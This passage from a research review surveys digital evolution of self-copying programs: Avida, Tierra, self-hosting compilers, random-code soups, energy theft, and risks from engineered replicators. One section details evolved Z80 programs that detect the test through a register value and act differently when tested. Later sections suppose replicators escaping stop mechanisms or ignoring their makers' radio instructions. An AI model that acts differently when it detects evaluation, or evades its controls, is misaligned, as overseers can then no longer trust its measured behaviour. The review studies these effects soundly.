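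The other five mutants also had a change in the decoding loop, reproduced in about 22,000 steps and copied nearly all their instructions. Hasegawa inferred that they were self-copiers too. The six mutants had four different reproduction times, so more than one mutation can probably produce a self-copier. Hasegawa suspected that some or all of the winners in the other four runs, which had changes only in their machinery, were also self-copiers. That would explain how they passed on those changes, which a description-based replicator does not do.

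In *Von Neumann Redux*, McMullin and Hasegawa express surprise that one mutation was enough, since several steps of reproduction have to fit together. But the ancestor already contained a complete copier, as von Neumann's design requires. Like the copy routine of Tierra's ancestor, this copier copied whatever its stored numbers pointed to, so a mutation only had to give it a new starting point and length. McMullin and Hasegawa call the change essentially irreversible, because a self-copier that returned to decoding would reproduce more slowly.

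The 20 runs in which the ancestor stayed ahead are weak evidence that the design can last, because they were short. In the run that Hasegawa traced, the mutant took more than two fifths of the run to become the most common program.

### Description-based replicators in Tierra

Declan Baugh, working with McMullin, tried the design in Tierra. In *Implementing von Neumann's architecture for machine self reproduction* (2015), Baugh reports that self-copiers also evolved there in preliminary runs. Later runs produced "pathological constructors", programs that rapidly made offspring unable to reproduce. In some cases these offspring filled the memory and the population died out.

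Pathological constructors arose when a copying error deleted a large part of a description. The program that inherited the shortened description still had complete machinery, because its parent had decoded the full version. It then built defective offspring quickly, because the shortened description took less time to decode and copy. A self-copier with a similar deletion would probably have lost part of its copying code and stopped reproducing immediately. In a constructor, the fatal effect came a generation later, so the mutant could harm the rest of the population first.

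In a longer experiment, Baugh and McMullin (2013, *Evolution of genotype-phenotype mapping in a von Neumann self-reproduction*) gave the ancestor a table with 64 entries, one for each possible instruction, although the machinery needed only 28 of these instructions to reproduce. The table and the working instructions took up at least 92 symbols, and the description had to encode them all, so the ancestor must have had at least 184 symbols, compared with 80 in Ray's self-copying ancestor.

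After about 250,000 generations, the 36 unused instructions had disappeared from the tables. Suppose that symbol 5 stands for an unused instruction X and symbol 6 for a needed instruction Y. If a mutation changes the description of the table's fifth entry from 5 to 6, the next table built from it gives Y for both symbols. X is then nowhere in the table, so a later change to the description cannot restore it without a matching error in building the machinery. Selection preserved the 28 needed instructions because programs that lost one could not reproduce.

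The programs apparently kept their machinery and description separate, since Baugh and McMullin could still count the entries in the programs' tables. But the constructor became less general, because it could no longer build machinery containing any of the 36 lost instructions. Von Neumann's argument for growing complexity depends on a constructor that can build many kinds of machine. Baugh and McMullin suggest that the duplicate entries might make programs more robust, because exchanging two symbols that stand for the same instruction does no harm. They had not yet tested whether selection favoured this.

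### Replicators that compile their own source code

Williams used a much more elaborate form of decoding in *Evolution of Tail-Call Optimization in a Population of Self-Hosting Compilers* (2013). A compiler translates source code, which people can write conveniently, into simpler instructions that a machine can run. Each replicator was a compiler that carried its own source code. To reproduce, it compiled that code into a new working program and gave the program a copy of the source.

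Williams argued that a good self-copier can improve little except by becoming shorter. A compiler can also improve by producing faster code. Since each of these compilers compiled itself, producing faster code also made its descendants compile faster. An improvement still had to save more time than its extra source code took to compile.

The possible improvement concerned function calls. Before calling a function, a program normally saves its place so that it can resume afterwards. This is unnecessary when the call is the last thing the current function does, but the ancestor always did it. A compiler could avoid the waste by adding a test in two places, one for functions with one argument and one for functions with two.

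Williams measured complexity by the number of tests that gave both possible answers during reproduction. He estimated how much work reproduction took by counting "returns", the steps in which the program went back to a saved place.

| Compiler | Tests | Returns |
|---|---|---|
| Ancestor | 8 | 551 |
| With one improvement | 9 | 333 or 432 |
| With both | 10 | 183 |

Each run began with 200 copies of the ancestor and lasted 100 generations. The compiler with both improvements evolved in 81 of 100 runs, after an average of 36 generations. In about a third of those 81 runs, the improvements arose in separate lineages and came together when the system combined two programs' source code.

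The rewards and the types of mutation helped a great deal. Selection alternated every ten generations between favouring programs with more tests and favouring programs with fewer returns. One type of mutation added a test that left the program's results unchanged, and another simplified code and occasionally turned such a test into a useful one. Adding a test slowed reproduction at first, so selection for efficiency alone would have opposed it. The periods that favoured more tests preserved the new ones until they could become useful, much as rewards for simpler tasks helped Avida's programs evolve EQU.

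Williams's system also tested each mutant and discarded any that could not produce a working daughter and granddaughter. This would have removed pathological constructors before they could harm the population.

### Why the results differed

The Avida replicator gained nothing from decoding, because its table only renumbered the instructions and its description was as long as its machinery. Even if decoding had been as fast as copying, a self-copier that had lost the description would have had to write only 322 instructions instead of 644. Under implicit fitness, a description-based replicator therefore needs a benefit that offsets this extra work, or a world in which it cannot easily become a self-copier. The compilers had both advantages. Better decoding made them reproduce faster, and Williams's mutations changed only the source code, which left no obvious route to self-copying.

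It is unclear how much of Williams's success came from compiling and how much from the fitness scores. He did not report runs that rewarded efficiency alone, or runs in which self-copiers evolved under the same alternating rewards. His experiment shows that a replicator can become more complex and more efficient when selection rewards each at different times, but it leaves open whether compilers would evolve this way if they competed only by leaving more copies.

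The evidence comes from only a few designs, and McMullin took part in or supervised all the Avida and Tierra trials. The Avida result rests on one ancestor and 30 short runs, in which Hasegawa fully traced only one mutant. Clark, Hickinbotham and Stepney have since built a version of Stringmol around von Neumann's design, described in *Semantic closure demonstrated by the evolution of a universal constructor architecture* (2017). McMullin and Hasegawa planned to change Avida to favour description-based replicators over self-copiers, which would give the decoding rule more time to evolve.

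## Replicators that arise from random code

People designed von Neumann's machine, Ray's ancestor and Williams's compilers. Barricelli's groups of numbers formed by themselves, but under a rule that let numbers multiply only in the presence of other numbers. Since the 1990s, other researchers have filled computer worlds with random instructions and waited for a self-copying program to appear. Their results show how easily replication can start by accident, and which replicators outcompete the others when nobody has designed the first one.

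### Amoeba and the odds of an accidental replicator

In the mid-1990s, Andrew Pargellis of Bell Laboratories built Amoeba, an early artificial world in which self-copying programs arose from random code. *Modelling of abiogenesis* (Tyler, 1996) quotes a description of it from *New Scientist*. The memory had 1,000 slots, and Pargellis filled 700 of them with random strings of 1 to 25 instructions, drawn from a set of 16. The computer ran the strings in turn while a "reaper" cleared slots. Most strings did nothing of interest, but some moved or copied pieces of code between slots. According to the magazine, 3% of these events produced a string that could copy itself.

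Pargellis later enlarged the set to 32 instructions, chosen so that a random string would need nine essential ones to replicate. *Spontaneous Generation and Colony Formation in the Amoeba World* (2000) reports that replicators with only seven appeared. They lived in colonies of about 200 and shared instruction pointers with their neighbours, much as Tierra's social programs did, so they could leave out the code for keeping their own. If all 32 instructions are equally likely at each position, a string that needs two fewer is about 1,000 (32²) times as likely to arise by chance. Replicators that depended on others were therefore more likely to appear, even before selection had acted on them. Selection then shortened the code further, and viruses appeared.

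Like Core World, Amoeba had no write protection. Greenbaum and Pargellis (2017), in *Self-Replicators Emerge from a Self-Organizing Prebiotic Computer World*, found that order in Amoeba built up in stages. First, some instructions became more common than others, then short blocks of code spread through memory, and finally some of these blocks combined into replicators.

Avida's language allows a direct estimate of how rare replicators are in random code. It has 26 instructions, so there are 26^15, or about 1.7 × 10^21, possible programs of 15 instructions. Adami and LaBar (2015), in *From Entropy to Information*, tested a billion of them at random and found 58 that could copy themselves. That is one in 17 million, about the chance of randomly picking the right instruction five times in a row. If the sample is typical, about 10^14 programs of this length can replicate.

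A program that can copy itself will not necessarily improve through evolution. *Does self-replication imply evolvability?* (2015) examined 170 replicators found by searching three billion random sequences. Most could evolve, but some never improved. In *Origin of life in a digital microcosm*, C G, LaBar and colleagues (2017) listed every replicator of the smallest size and found that they differed in how well they evolved and how often they beat the others.

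### Soups of paired programs

The best-known recent experiments, reported in *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues at Google, 2024), used a "soup" of 131,072 programs, each made of 64 random bytes. The programs are in BFF, a variant of the minimal programming language Brainfuck. Only ten of the 256 possible bytes are instructions, and the rest do nothing. The instructions move two heads along the memory, increase or decrease the byte under a head, copy a byte from one head's position to the other's, and repeat a section of code.

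In each epoch, the simulator pairs the programs at random and treats every pair as follows:

1. It joins the two programs into one tape of 128 bytes.
2. It runs the tape from the first byte, up to a fixed number of steps. The code can change any byte on the tape, including its own.
3. It cuts the tape in half and returns both halves to the soup.

The simulator never copies or scores programs. If the first program in a pair happens to contain a loop that copies its own bytes over the second, two copies return to the soup. Each program runs first in about half of its pairings, so a replicator that always succeeded when it ran first would increase its numbers by half in each epoch. If nothing damaged it, a single replicator could fill most of the soup in a few dozen epochs.

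The team detected takeovers by compressing the soup, because a soup full of copies compresses far better than random bytes. Replicators took over within 16,000 epochs in 40% of 1,000 runs. In Nautilus, Agüera y Arcas describes an early run in which imperfect replicators arose almost immediately and copying of whole tapes began abruptly after about 6 million interactions.

Several controls tested where the replicators came from. Any replicator present from the start should have spread quickly, but only 3 of 1,000 very short runs ended in a takeover. When the team planted a hand-written replicator in such soups, it took over in 22% of runs, so short runs were long enough for one to spread. Replicators also arose without any mutation, and about half the runs still ended in a takeover when the team fixed the pairings in advance. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that replicators arose mainly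 because programs rewrote themselves and each other.

The starting point of execution seems to matter more than the pairing scheme. In *Computational Evolution*, Tesnar reran the code so that each program ran once in first place and once in second, and replicators still arose. None arose when execution began at a random point on the joined tape. A copying loop then has no fixed place to start, and the first program loses its advantage over the second.

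Replicators also arose in versions of the language Forth and on two emulated microprocessors from the 1970s, the Zilog Z80 and the Intel 8080. On the Z80, the first replicators copied themselves into their partners using the stack, an area of memory that the processor fills from the end backwards. Later ones used an instruction that copies a whole block of memory. Replicators arose on the 8080 even though it has no such instruction. The results therefore do not depend on a language invented for the purpose.

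No replicators arose in SUBLEQ, a single-instruction language that can express any computation. The shortest replicator the team could write in it was much longer than those that had arisen elsewhere, and was probably too long for a random search to find. This result is consistent with Cotler and colleagues' proof that computing power does not guarantee replication.

### How much is due to chance

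The compression test could detect a replicator only after it had spread. Two years later, some of the same researchers built a test for single programs. In *BFF*, Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026) place a program in front of random bytes, run it, and repeat the process with its offspring for five generations, in several parallel lines. The program counts as a replicator if at least 48 of its 64 bytes come out consistently. The test allows for bytes that play no part in copying, and for replicators that write themselves backwards and return to their original order in the next generation.

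Knierim and colleagues used this test to measure how many programs a search has to try before it finds the first replicator. A BFF soup took 5 million on average. They compared this with searches in which programs never interacted and bytes changed only at random. Some of these searches drew all 256 byte values equally often, and others drew certain values more often.

| How the search chose new bytes | Entirely new programs | 1 byte in 50 changed per step | 1 byte in 200 changed per step |
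|---|---|---|---|
| All values equally often | 29 million | 200 million | 950 million |
| As often as a soup writes them shortly before a takeover | 1.7 million | 10 million | 35 million |
| Half instructions, half other values | 450,000 | 2.1 million | 7.9 million |
| The same, with the value 64 added to the instructions | 94,000 | 520,000 | 1.9 million |

The value 64 helps because it can place the two heads exactly one program's length apart, as a copying loop requires. The best random search needed about a fiftieth as many programs as the soup. Knierim and colleagues conclude that interaction between programs is not an unusually powerful way to find replicators.

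The researchers also tested whether replicators have to be assembled gradually from smaller pieces that spread first. They cancelled every interaction that joined copied pieces beyond a set level of complexity. Replicators still appeared, though somewhat later when the limit was very strict. Even when the researchers banned copying, so that programs could only raise or lower single bytes, 40% of runs found a replicator within 50 million epochs. The limits did stop replicators from taking over. Chance is therefore enough to produce the first replicator, but it needs interaction to spread because it has no other way to write a copy.

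The best random search weakens the 2024 conclusion less than it seems to, because the experimenters designed that search knowing which bytes were instructions and why 64 was useful. Without this knowledge, random search needed about six times as many programs as the soup when it drew entirely new ones, and at least 40 times as many when it changed bytes at about the rate that a soup does. A soup starts with all bytes equally common and shifts towards useful ones on its own, much as the instructions in Amoeba first became unequally common. Interaction therefore helps a search that starts without knowledge of the language, although a person who has that knowledge can easily do better.

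The new figures also support one of the 2024 controls. If one random program in 29 million replicates, about 0.45% of soups with 131,072 programs contain a replicator at the start. If the replicator takes over in 22% of those soups, about one short run in 1,000 should succeed, compared with the three that did. The match is only rough because the two studies used different dialects of BFF.

### Replicators that also solve problems

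In *Computational Life*, a program could succeed only by copying itself. *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, by Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues, gave programs a reason to calculate as well. Their world held 524,288 random Z80 programs of 32 bytes each, divided equally among 32 grids. Each grid's task was to calculate a different polynomial, such as 2n, n² + n or n³. The Z80 has no multiplication instruction, so the harder tasks require loops of repeated addition.

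In each epoch, a program has a 1 in 64 chance of having one byte changed at random. The simulator then runs it alone on three different inputs between 0 and 15. A program that answers all three correctly is much more likely to meet a partner, while one that fails still has a 30% chance. The meeting works as in BFF, so solving the task gives a program more opportunities to copy itself, but the program's own code must still do the copying. In Avida, by contrast, the experimenter supplies a program that can already copy itself, and solving a task speeds it up.

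The first successful replicators were chains of "load" and "push" instructions. A load puts two bytes in a register, and a push writes them to the stack, which starts at the far end of the partner's memory. Each load-push pair takes up four bytes but writes only two, so the chain has to fill all 32 bytes. As these replicators spread, the number of solved tasks fell, because the replicators had no room for a solution and overwrote programs that had begun to solve tasks.

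Compact replicators later displaced the chains. They used LDIR, the Z80's block-copy instruction, which needs only a starting point, a destination and a length. Most of these values were already in the registers when a program started, so a working replicator needed only four bytes. The other 28 bytes could be used to solve a task, and LDIR copied them too. The number of solved tasks rose only after LDIR replicators had spread.

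The compact replicators were also harder to break. In the four-byte version, a random change hits an unused byte 28 times out of 32 (88%), whereas nearly every byte of a load–push chain matters. Cicala and colleagues confirmed the difference by mutating replicators one, four or eight times in succession and checking whether they could still copy themselves. This robustness was enough for LDIR to take over even without tasks, but the change took longer.

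The team then disabled LDIR and two related instructions. Replicators still arose, using LDD, which copies one byte at a time. An LDD replicator needs its own loop, and the version the team tested took up eleven bytes. It was more robust than the chains but less robust than the LDIR replicators. With tasks, LDD replicators consistently took over, though much more slowly than LDIR replicators had. Without tasks, the takeover was still incomplete after ten million epochs. A useful function can therefore influence how a lineage copies itself. Here it favoured replicators that left space for the function, whereas streamlining in Tierra removed whatever was not needed for copying.

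Harder tasks evolved only when solutions could travel between grids. Normally, 5% of programs met a partner from anywhere in the world. When the team stopped this exchange, no grid solved anything beyond linear tasks. Giving the whole population a single task helped little, although 32 times as many programs then worked on it. Such populations solved at most 15 of the 32 tasks, and partial credit for nearly correct answers made no significant difference. As with EQU in Avida, complex functions evolved from simpler ones that were already rewarded.

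### When the simulator does the copying

The programs had to evolve copying and problem-solving together. To see what they could do with copying provided, the team used a control version in which the simulator replaced the second program in a pair with an exact copy of the first. The team ran each version 2,000 times.

| Tasks | Runs that solved a task, copying evolved | Runs that solved a task, copying provided |
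|---|---|---|
| 18 linear | Large majority | Large majority |
| 10 quadratic | About 50–60% | Over 96% on average |
| 4 cubic | 3.8–7.0% | 21.0–30.8% |

Programs in the control version could use all 32 bytes for the task and were always copied without error. The control also discarded any changes a program made to itself during the test. The experiment does not show how much each difference contributed to the gap, but lack of space is unlikely to explain all of it. When copying was provided, evolved solutions for n² and n² + n took only nine and eight bytes respectively, which would easily have fitted beside a compact copying routine. Errors, or conflicts between copying and the task over the same registers, may have mattered more.

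When copying had to evolve, solutions to a given task evolved from solutions to a wider range of other tasks. This held at every mutation rate the team tried, so extra mutation alone does not explain it. But this variety did not lead to more solutions. Leaving replication to the programs was a disadvantage in this experiment for someone who only wants a problem solved.

### Programs that behave differently when tested

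Cicala and colleagues also penalised programs for running too long during the test. If a program passed after an average of k steps, its chance of meeting a partner was

p = 1.0 − C × k / 512

where 512 is the maximum number of steps and C sets the strength of the penalty. The usual value of C was 0.3, and the team tried values from 0 to 0.7.

| Steps used in the test | Chance of meeting a partner, C = 0.3 | Chance of meeting a partner, C = 0.7 |
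|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| 512 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Failed the test | 0.30 | 0.30 |

At the usual penalty for long execution, a program that stops after 50 steps meets partners 39% more often than one that runs to the 512-step limit. At the strongest penalty, a program that uses all 512 steps gains nothing from a correct answer. The penalty did not change how often solutions evolved, but programs came to include a HALT instruction that stopped them once they had the answer. Across 800 runs, programs tended to run for fewer steps when the penalty was stronger (rank correlation −0.61).

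In a minority of runs, programs halted early only when the simulator was testing them. The simulator put the test input in register D, so D was nonzero for 15 of the 16 possible inputs. When two programs met, D always started at zero. A program that halted only if D was nonzero could therefore stop as soon as it had answered a test, but keep running and copy itself when it met another program. This behaviour became more common as the penalty increased, although the correlation was weak (0.21).

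Some lineages used the same difference to skip copying during the test, when the only "partner" was a blank area of memory that the simulator later discarded. One program that calculates n² does this with a few bytes that have two meanings:

1. The program reaches a four-byte instruction that loads a number from memory. Its last two bytes are the code for LDIR, but here the processor reads them as part of an address, so it copies nothing.
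2. The program adds D to a running total, which comes to zero only if D is zero.
3. If the total is not zero, the program calculates n² and halts.
4. If the total is zero, the program jumps back to the second byte of the load instruction. Read from there, the same bytes form two different instructions, and the second is LDIR, which copies the program into its partner.

The n² program took about 26 steps on average in the test. A program for the much easier task of doubling a number took 55, because it copied itself every time. The n² program also copied itself when the input was zero, but that used only some extra steps.

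Skipping the copy gives only a small advantage. It saves 32 to 46 steps, which raises the chance of meeting a partner by two to three percentage points at the usual penalty and by four to six at the strongest penalty. Most of the benefit comes from halting at all, which requires no information about the test. This, along with the difficulty of evolving code that branches correctly, may be why test-dependent behaviour stayed uncommon.

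Ofria's programs in Avida also responded to inputs that differed between a test and the main world, but they escaped deletion by doing so. In the Z80 soup, copying during the test was only wasteful, and programs that skipped it still gave correct answers. The penalty made programs faster where the simulator measured them but put no pressure on their speed elsewhere. Starting D at the same values in both situations would remove this cue. Programs could still distinguish a test from a real meeting by the blank memory beside them, although Cicala and colleagues do not report any that did.

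### Stealing under an energy budget

Replicators in these soups survive by overwriting others, but Jha, Cicala and colleagues (2026) studied a limited form of cooperation in *Tapes Together Strong*. They gave each of 16,384 random Z80 programs 24 units of energy per epoch, and a program uses one unit for every instruction it executes. Paired programs run at the same time, and the one with more energy runs faster. If they hold E₁ and E₂ units, the first executes the next instruction with probability E₁ / (E₁ + E₂).

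A new instruction, STEAL, takes energy from the partner, but 20% of it is lost. Suppose that copying takes 11 units and a theft takes 16 from the victim. Leaving out the unit spent on STEAL itself, a program's energy changes as follows in one meeting:

| | Partner does not steal | Partner steals |
|---|---|---|
| Program does not steal | +13 | −3 |
| Program steals | +25.8 | +9.8 |

A program does better by stealing energy whatever its partner does, yet two programs that steal from each other both end up with less than two that don't. This is the prisoner's dilemma, the standard model of a conflict between individual and shared interests. In most such models, cheating wins when individuals meet at random and remember nothing. Here, replicators evolved from random code and stealing remained rare, even with random pairing. Jha and colleagues call programs that do not steal "cooperative", although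 these programs still overwrite their partners.

Their explanation is that theft leaves less energy for both programs, which slows copying and makes it less likely to finish. Programs that do not steal build up reserves and run faster in later meetings. Another likely reason, not given in the table, is that a successful replicator soon copies itself into its partner's memory, so any energy it stole from the partner is taken from its own offspring, and a fifth of that energy is wasted. Stealing then helps only if the extra energy decides which program overwrites the other.

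A simplified model by Jha and colleagues supports this reading. Each individual either always steals or never steals, and of two individuals, the one with more energy is more likely to replicate. Thieves took over when replication depended on energy after the theft, but individuals that never stole took over when it depended on energy before the theft, even though the gains and losses were the same in both cases.

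Thieves also remained a minority, below 20%, in runs without mutation, so mutation alone does not explain why stealing was rare. The energy wasted in each theft does not explain it either. In another set of runs, the team made STEAL easier to evolve and varied the share of stolen energy that a thief kept from 25% to 95%. The share of thieves stayed between 17% and 21%, with no clear trend. It ranged more widely, from 8% to 31%, when the team varied the size of each theft, but in no regular pattern, so the cause of the rarity is not fully clear.

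Stealing did spread under other rules. In one variant, programs with more than half the maximum energy received no free supply, and the richer program in each pair always ran first. A large part of the population stole when each theft took a fixed 16 units, but not when the simulator chose at random which program ran first. Whether stealing spread therefore depended on how energy affected copying.

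Restricting programs to interacting with their neighbours made the most difference when the energy supply was uneven. In worlds where some places received much more energy than others, populations with random pairing collapsed into simple programs with little energy. When programs interacted only with their neighbours, efficient replicators evolved in the rich areas and then spread into the poor ones.

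Finally, the team made programs earn their energy by doing sums. A program could add a fixed number to its own input, or add its input to its partner's, which took more instructions. If both programs did the joint sum, each earned 144 units, compared with 120 if both did the simpler one. But if only one did the joint sum, it earned 48 and its partner earned 168. When free energy was scarce, populations still came to favour the joint sum, more strongly when programs interacted only with their neighbours. Stealing increased for a time while the longer programs evolved, then became rare again.

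## How far the results apply to replicators that people engineer

Most of the researchers in the earlier sections built their worlds hoping that replicators would evolve in them. Someone who engineers a self-copying machine or program for a practical purpose would usually prefer descendants that stay as designed. The argument that such replicators would change anyway runs as follows:

1. The replicators go on copying themselves for many generations without anyone checking each copy.
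2. Some copies differ from their parents, and their own offspring inherit the differences.
3. Some of the altered replicators still work, and a few leave more copies than the original.
4. The population makes enough copies, over enough generations, for changes to spread or build up.
5. The population therefore drifts from its design, in the ways the experiments showed: replicators lose functions, live off one another and get round limits.

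Nothing in the first four statements is specific to computers. Evolution needs only copying, heritable variation and unequal success, and Spiegelman's RNA shrank in a test tube much as Tierra's programs shrank in memory. But the experimenters made evolution easy, mostly by setting high mutation rates, choosing languages that tolerate mutations, starting with short genomes and running populations for thousands of generations.

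### What the experimenters supplied

The systems differ enough from one another to test some of these objections.

| System | Source of mutation | Genome length at the start | Protection between replicators | Rewards beyond copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barricelli's numbers | Mostly collisions between numbers | No founder; groups of a few cells formed | None | None at first; later, winning a game |
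| Evoloops | Collisions between loops | 13 "grow" signals in one set of runs | None | None |
| Tierra | Imposed bit flips and faulty instructions; parasites also moved code | 80 instructions | Against writing, but not against reading or running | None |
| Avida | Imposed copying errors | 15–100 instructions in most runs | Separate memories, but offspring replace neighbours | Processor time for tasks |
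| Stringmol | Errors in the copy instruction | 65 symbols | None between strings that bind | None |
| BFF soup | Imposed byte changes; programs also rewrote each other | 64 random bytes | None | None |
| Z80 soup | Imposed byte changes; programs also rewrote each other | 32 random bytes | None | More meetings for correct answers |

Evolution sometimes occurred without mutation imposed by an experimenter. Sayama's loops had no imposed mutation, BFF replicators arose even with it switched off, and in Tierra the parasites' inaccurate copying could eventually supply enough variation by itself. A perfectly reliable copy instruction therefore doesn't rule out heritable change if replicators can interfere with one another.

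Parasites arose in Tierra and in worlds that gave organisms no protection from one another. *Cultivating Machine Intelligence* (2026) credits Avida with introducing isolated organisms, and parasites appear there only when the experimenter allows them. Engineered replicators would face parasites only if one could use another's code, tools or energy. A robot that assembles any design it receives would be vulnerable, much as Tierra's ancestor was because parasites could run its copy routine.

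All seven systems began with genomes of about a hundred units or fewer, and each copy took almost no time or material to make. Comparing them cannot show how a replicator would evolve if it had a long genome and its copies took a lot of time or material.

### Whether the copies would vary

Ordinary software can copy a file exactly, and a population of exact copies cannot evolve. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a survey of machines that build copies of themselves, Freitas and Merkle (2004) treat exact copying as central to safe design. They consider the ability to evolve undesirable in manufacturing machines and argue that strictly accurate copying would suppress it.

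Physical machines could also pass on changes that are not in their stored description. Freitas and Merkle quote a warning from the nanotechnology writer Chris Phoenix that a faulty robot arm might build arms with the same fault, even if the blueprint had not changed. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, compared this to prions, misfolded proteins that pass on their shape without any change in a gene. In von Neumann's design, offspring normally don't inherit damage to their parent's machinery. The faulty arm is an exception because the damage affects how it builds new arms, and checking the description would not reveal the fault.

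The case for heritable variation is therefore stronger for machines that build physical parts than for programs that copy files.

### Why Ray put Tierra on a virtual machine

Ray first planned to let his programs compete in the memory of a real computer, about a year after a worm had spread across the internet in November 1988. Levy (1992) reports in *Artificial life* that Ray meant to use an isolated machine labelled "containment facility", with metal bars over its disk drive and serial port. Levy points out that carelessness or sabotage could still have carried the programs to other machines. Unlike the worm, the programs would have kept evolving, and selection would have favoured those hardest to eradicate.

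Chris Langton and Doyne Farmer, whom Ray visited at Los Alamos, suggested simulating an imaginary computer, or virtual machine, inside the real one. The programs' language would work only in the simulation, so a copy taken outside it could not run. Ray adopted the idea and wrote that his programs posed no more threat than a word processor's text files. The virtual machine also let him move the system to new hardware and design a language in which programs would be more likely to survive a mutation.

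Ray thought this last advantage might make the others irrelevant. If mutated code on real machines almost never worked, programs could not evolve into a threat there. His precautions show that he took the risk seriously, but they are not evidence that self-copying code would have evolved outside the virtual machine.

### Is ordinary code too brittle to evolve?

Ray called the machine languages of real computers "brittle", by which he meant that "the ratio of viable programs to possible programs is virtually zero". He wrote that almost any mutation would produce a program that did not work. He quoted Farmer and Alletta Belin, who thought overcoming brittleness was probably the central problem in artificial life.

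Programs can evolve even when only a small share of possible programs are viable. Self-copiers are extremely rare among random programs in Avida's language, yet Avida's programs evolve readily. Evolution depends more on how many small changes to a working program leave it working. Even in Tierra, by Ray's count, four out of five possible bit flips in a marker symbol destroy the marker, and most of the ancestor's instructions are marker symbols. Ray recalled that the Los Alamos researchers had expected his instructions to be too brittle to evolve as well. Tierra's programs evolved anyway, which is a reason for caution about similar predictions.

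The experiments with random code provide more direct evidence, because replicators arose and evolved on emulated Z80 processors, whose instruction set was designed for practical computing. The most compact kind could survive most random changes. These results refute the broad claim that real machine code cannot support evolution. They are weaker evidence about ordinary software, because the simulator gave every program direct access to a partner's memory. A program on a modern computer has to deal with an operating system, file formats and access permissions each time it copies itself.

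People may also design replicators that are more brittle than evolved ones. Freitas and Merkle quote Yudkowsky's observation that organisms are easy to evolve because they have evolved, whereas human designs "contain precise patterns that break easily". Eric Drexler, a pioneer of nanotechnology, likewise thought that a molecular replicator would not automatically be able to evolve, and that giving it that ability would be "a distinct and challenging goal". Ray's ancestor program is a partial counterexample, because it evolved although he had not designed it to, but its language tolerated random changes well. Freitas and Merkle's reasoning implies that a replicator designed by an evolutionary algorithm would be less brittle, because the algorithm would already have selected designs that small changes could improve.

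Brittleness protects only the functions that a replicator needs for copying, since a lineage can lose any other function and still reproduce. Brittle code therefore makes new abilities unlikely to evolve, but it does not prevent the loss of existing ones that copying doesn't require.

Two papers from 2026 extend the evidence from digital evolution to self-copying AI systems. *Cultivating Machine Intelligence*, which proposes a world of self-replicating neural networks, treats Tierra as proof that evolution is "substrate-neutral", or independent of its medium, but Tierra ran on a single virtual machine, which is too little evidence for that claim. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, ran experiments with small language models, programs that learn to generate text. Copying a model's file would introduce no errors, so Hintze instead had each model write out a genome, a Python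 program that trained the next model to write the same genome. Of the first 60 offspring, 17 contained errors, all of them fatal. Hintze then made a deliberately poor copier whose training settings were stored in comment lines, which Python ignores but a small decoder reads. Errors in those lines could change the settings without breaking the program, and average copying fidelity rose from 5.5% to 92% over 16 generations. Brittleness thus depends on how a program is organised as well as on its language. Another lineage began with the answers to 100 questions, which selection did not reward, and could answer only 84 after 300 generations. The models were tiny, however, and Hintze thinks large models cannot yet feasibly reproduce by teaching their offspring, for both technical and economic reasons.

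### Enough copies and generations

Each Avida run by Lenski and colleagues involved about 58 million births and 13 million mutations. Ellery and Eiben, in *To Evolve or Not to Evolve?*, describe a very different population, in which machines would build copies of themselves from materials on the Moon. Each machine would make two others per generation, so there would be about two million after 13 generations.

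Ellery and Eiben discuss two error rates for copying the machines' stored information: one in 10⁹ bits, which space systems routinely achieve, and one in 10¹⁵, which they consider desirable. If the description were a million bits long, the population would have these chances to change:

| Error rate per bit | Copies with a new error | New errors among two million copies |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁹ | 1 in 1,000 | About 2,000 |
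| 10⁻¹⁵ | 1 in a billion | About 0.002 |

At the higher error rate, thousands of machines might carry altered descriptions, but an improvement would have little time to spread. A variant that left 5% more offspring would not quite double relative to the others in 13 generations (1.05^13 ≈ 1.9). At the lower rate, the whole population would probably contain no copying errors. Ellery and Eiben call evolutionary divergence in a growing population of such machines "inevitable". That claim is reasonable if copying continues indefinitely, but too strong for 13 generations of very accurate copying. They also cite the Avida finding that some replicators never improve, and suggest that engineers might design machines in which every mutation is harmful.

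However, the figure of 13 generations assumes that the machines stop on schedule. The machines can copy themselves without the mechanism that stops them. If that mechanism failed in one machine and its offspring inherited the fault, that lineage would keep growing after the others had stopped.

Software can go through generations much faster than physical machines. In *More Recent Developments*, a chapter of their history of self-replicators, Taylor and Dorin (2020) note that existing physical replicators need so much time and such specialised surroundings that significant evolution is still a long way off. The obstacle to evolution in physical machines is therefore the small number of generations, while in software it is more often the lack of copying errors.

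### Factories and space probes

*The Next Evolution*, the closing chapter of Taylor and Dorin's book, sorts replicators by what people want from them. Standard-replicators copy themselves faithfully, maker-replicators also manufacture other things, and evo-replicators are meant to evolve. Nearly all the evidence from artificial life comes from simple evo-replicators, but factories would need maker-replicators, which tend to have much more complex designs. Taylor and Dorin expect the first major progress in physical replication to come from molecular-scale maker-replicators. They consider large physical evo-replicators the least likely of all the kinds they discuss to appear soon.

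A useful maker might still need some capacity for change. *More Recent Developments* describes a 1980 NASA study of self-replicating machines for space, which concluded that a machine able to reproduce in largely unstructured surroundings would probably also need to reprogram itself to some extent. Robert Freitas took part in that study, but he and Merkle later argued that manufacturing replicators could be made incapable of evolving. Foresight Institute's *Drexler calms fears of runaway replicators* goes further and reports that highly productive nanotechnology would not need self-replication, which would make the argument's first premise false.

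The NASA study's conclusion does not by itself imply that the machines would evolve, because a machine could reprogram itself without passing the changes to its offspring. Digital experiments cannot show how much flexibility a factory on the Moon would need, because their replicators never had to find raw materials or repair themselves.

Taylor and Dorin warn that physical self-copying machines that can evolve could do more damage than invasive species. They argue that even simple ones might deprive living things of matter, energy and space. This concern depends mainly on how fast such machines could multiply in the physical world, which digital experiments do not test. The experiments also give little support to the idea that replicators would keep gaining abilities, since Taylor and Dorin report that artificial evolving systems typically produce a burst of new adaptations and then settle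 into a fairly stable state. They suggest that software replicators might be used to test ways to limit evolution in physical ones.

The physicist Frank Tipler argued that no other intelligent species exists, because such a species would have sent self-replicating space probes throughout the galaxy. According to Taylor and Dorin, he thought a probe could never become obsolete, since its makers could send it new designs by radio. This assumes that probes would still follow radio instructions after many generations of copying. In Avida, functions disappeared when programs could reproduce just as well without them, and a probe that didn't follow instructions might copy itself as well as one that did. Tipler's argument about other species could still hold, because probes that no longer followed instructions might have spread throughout the galaxy anyway.
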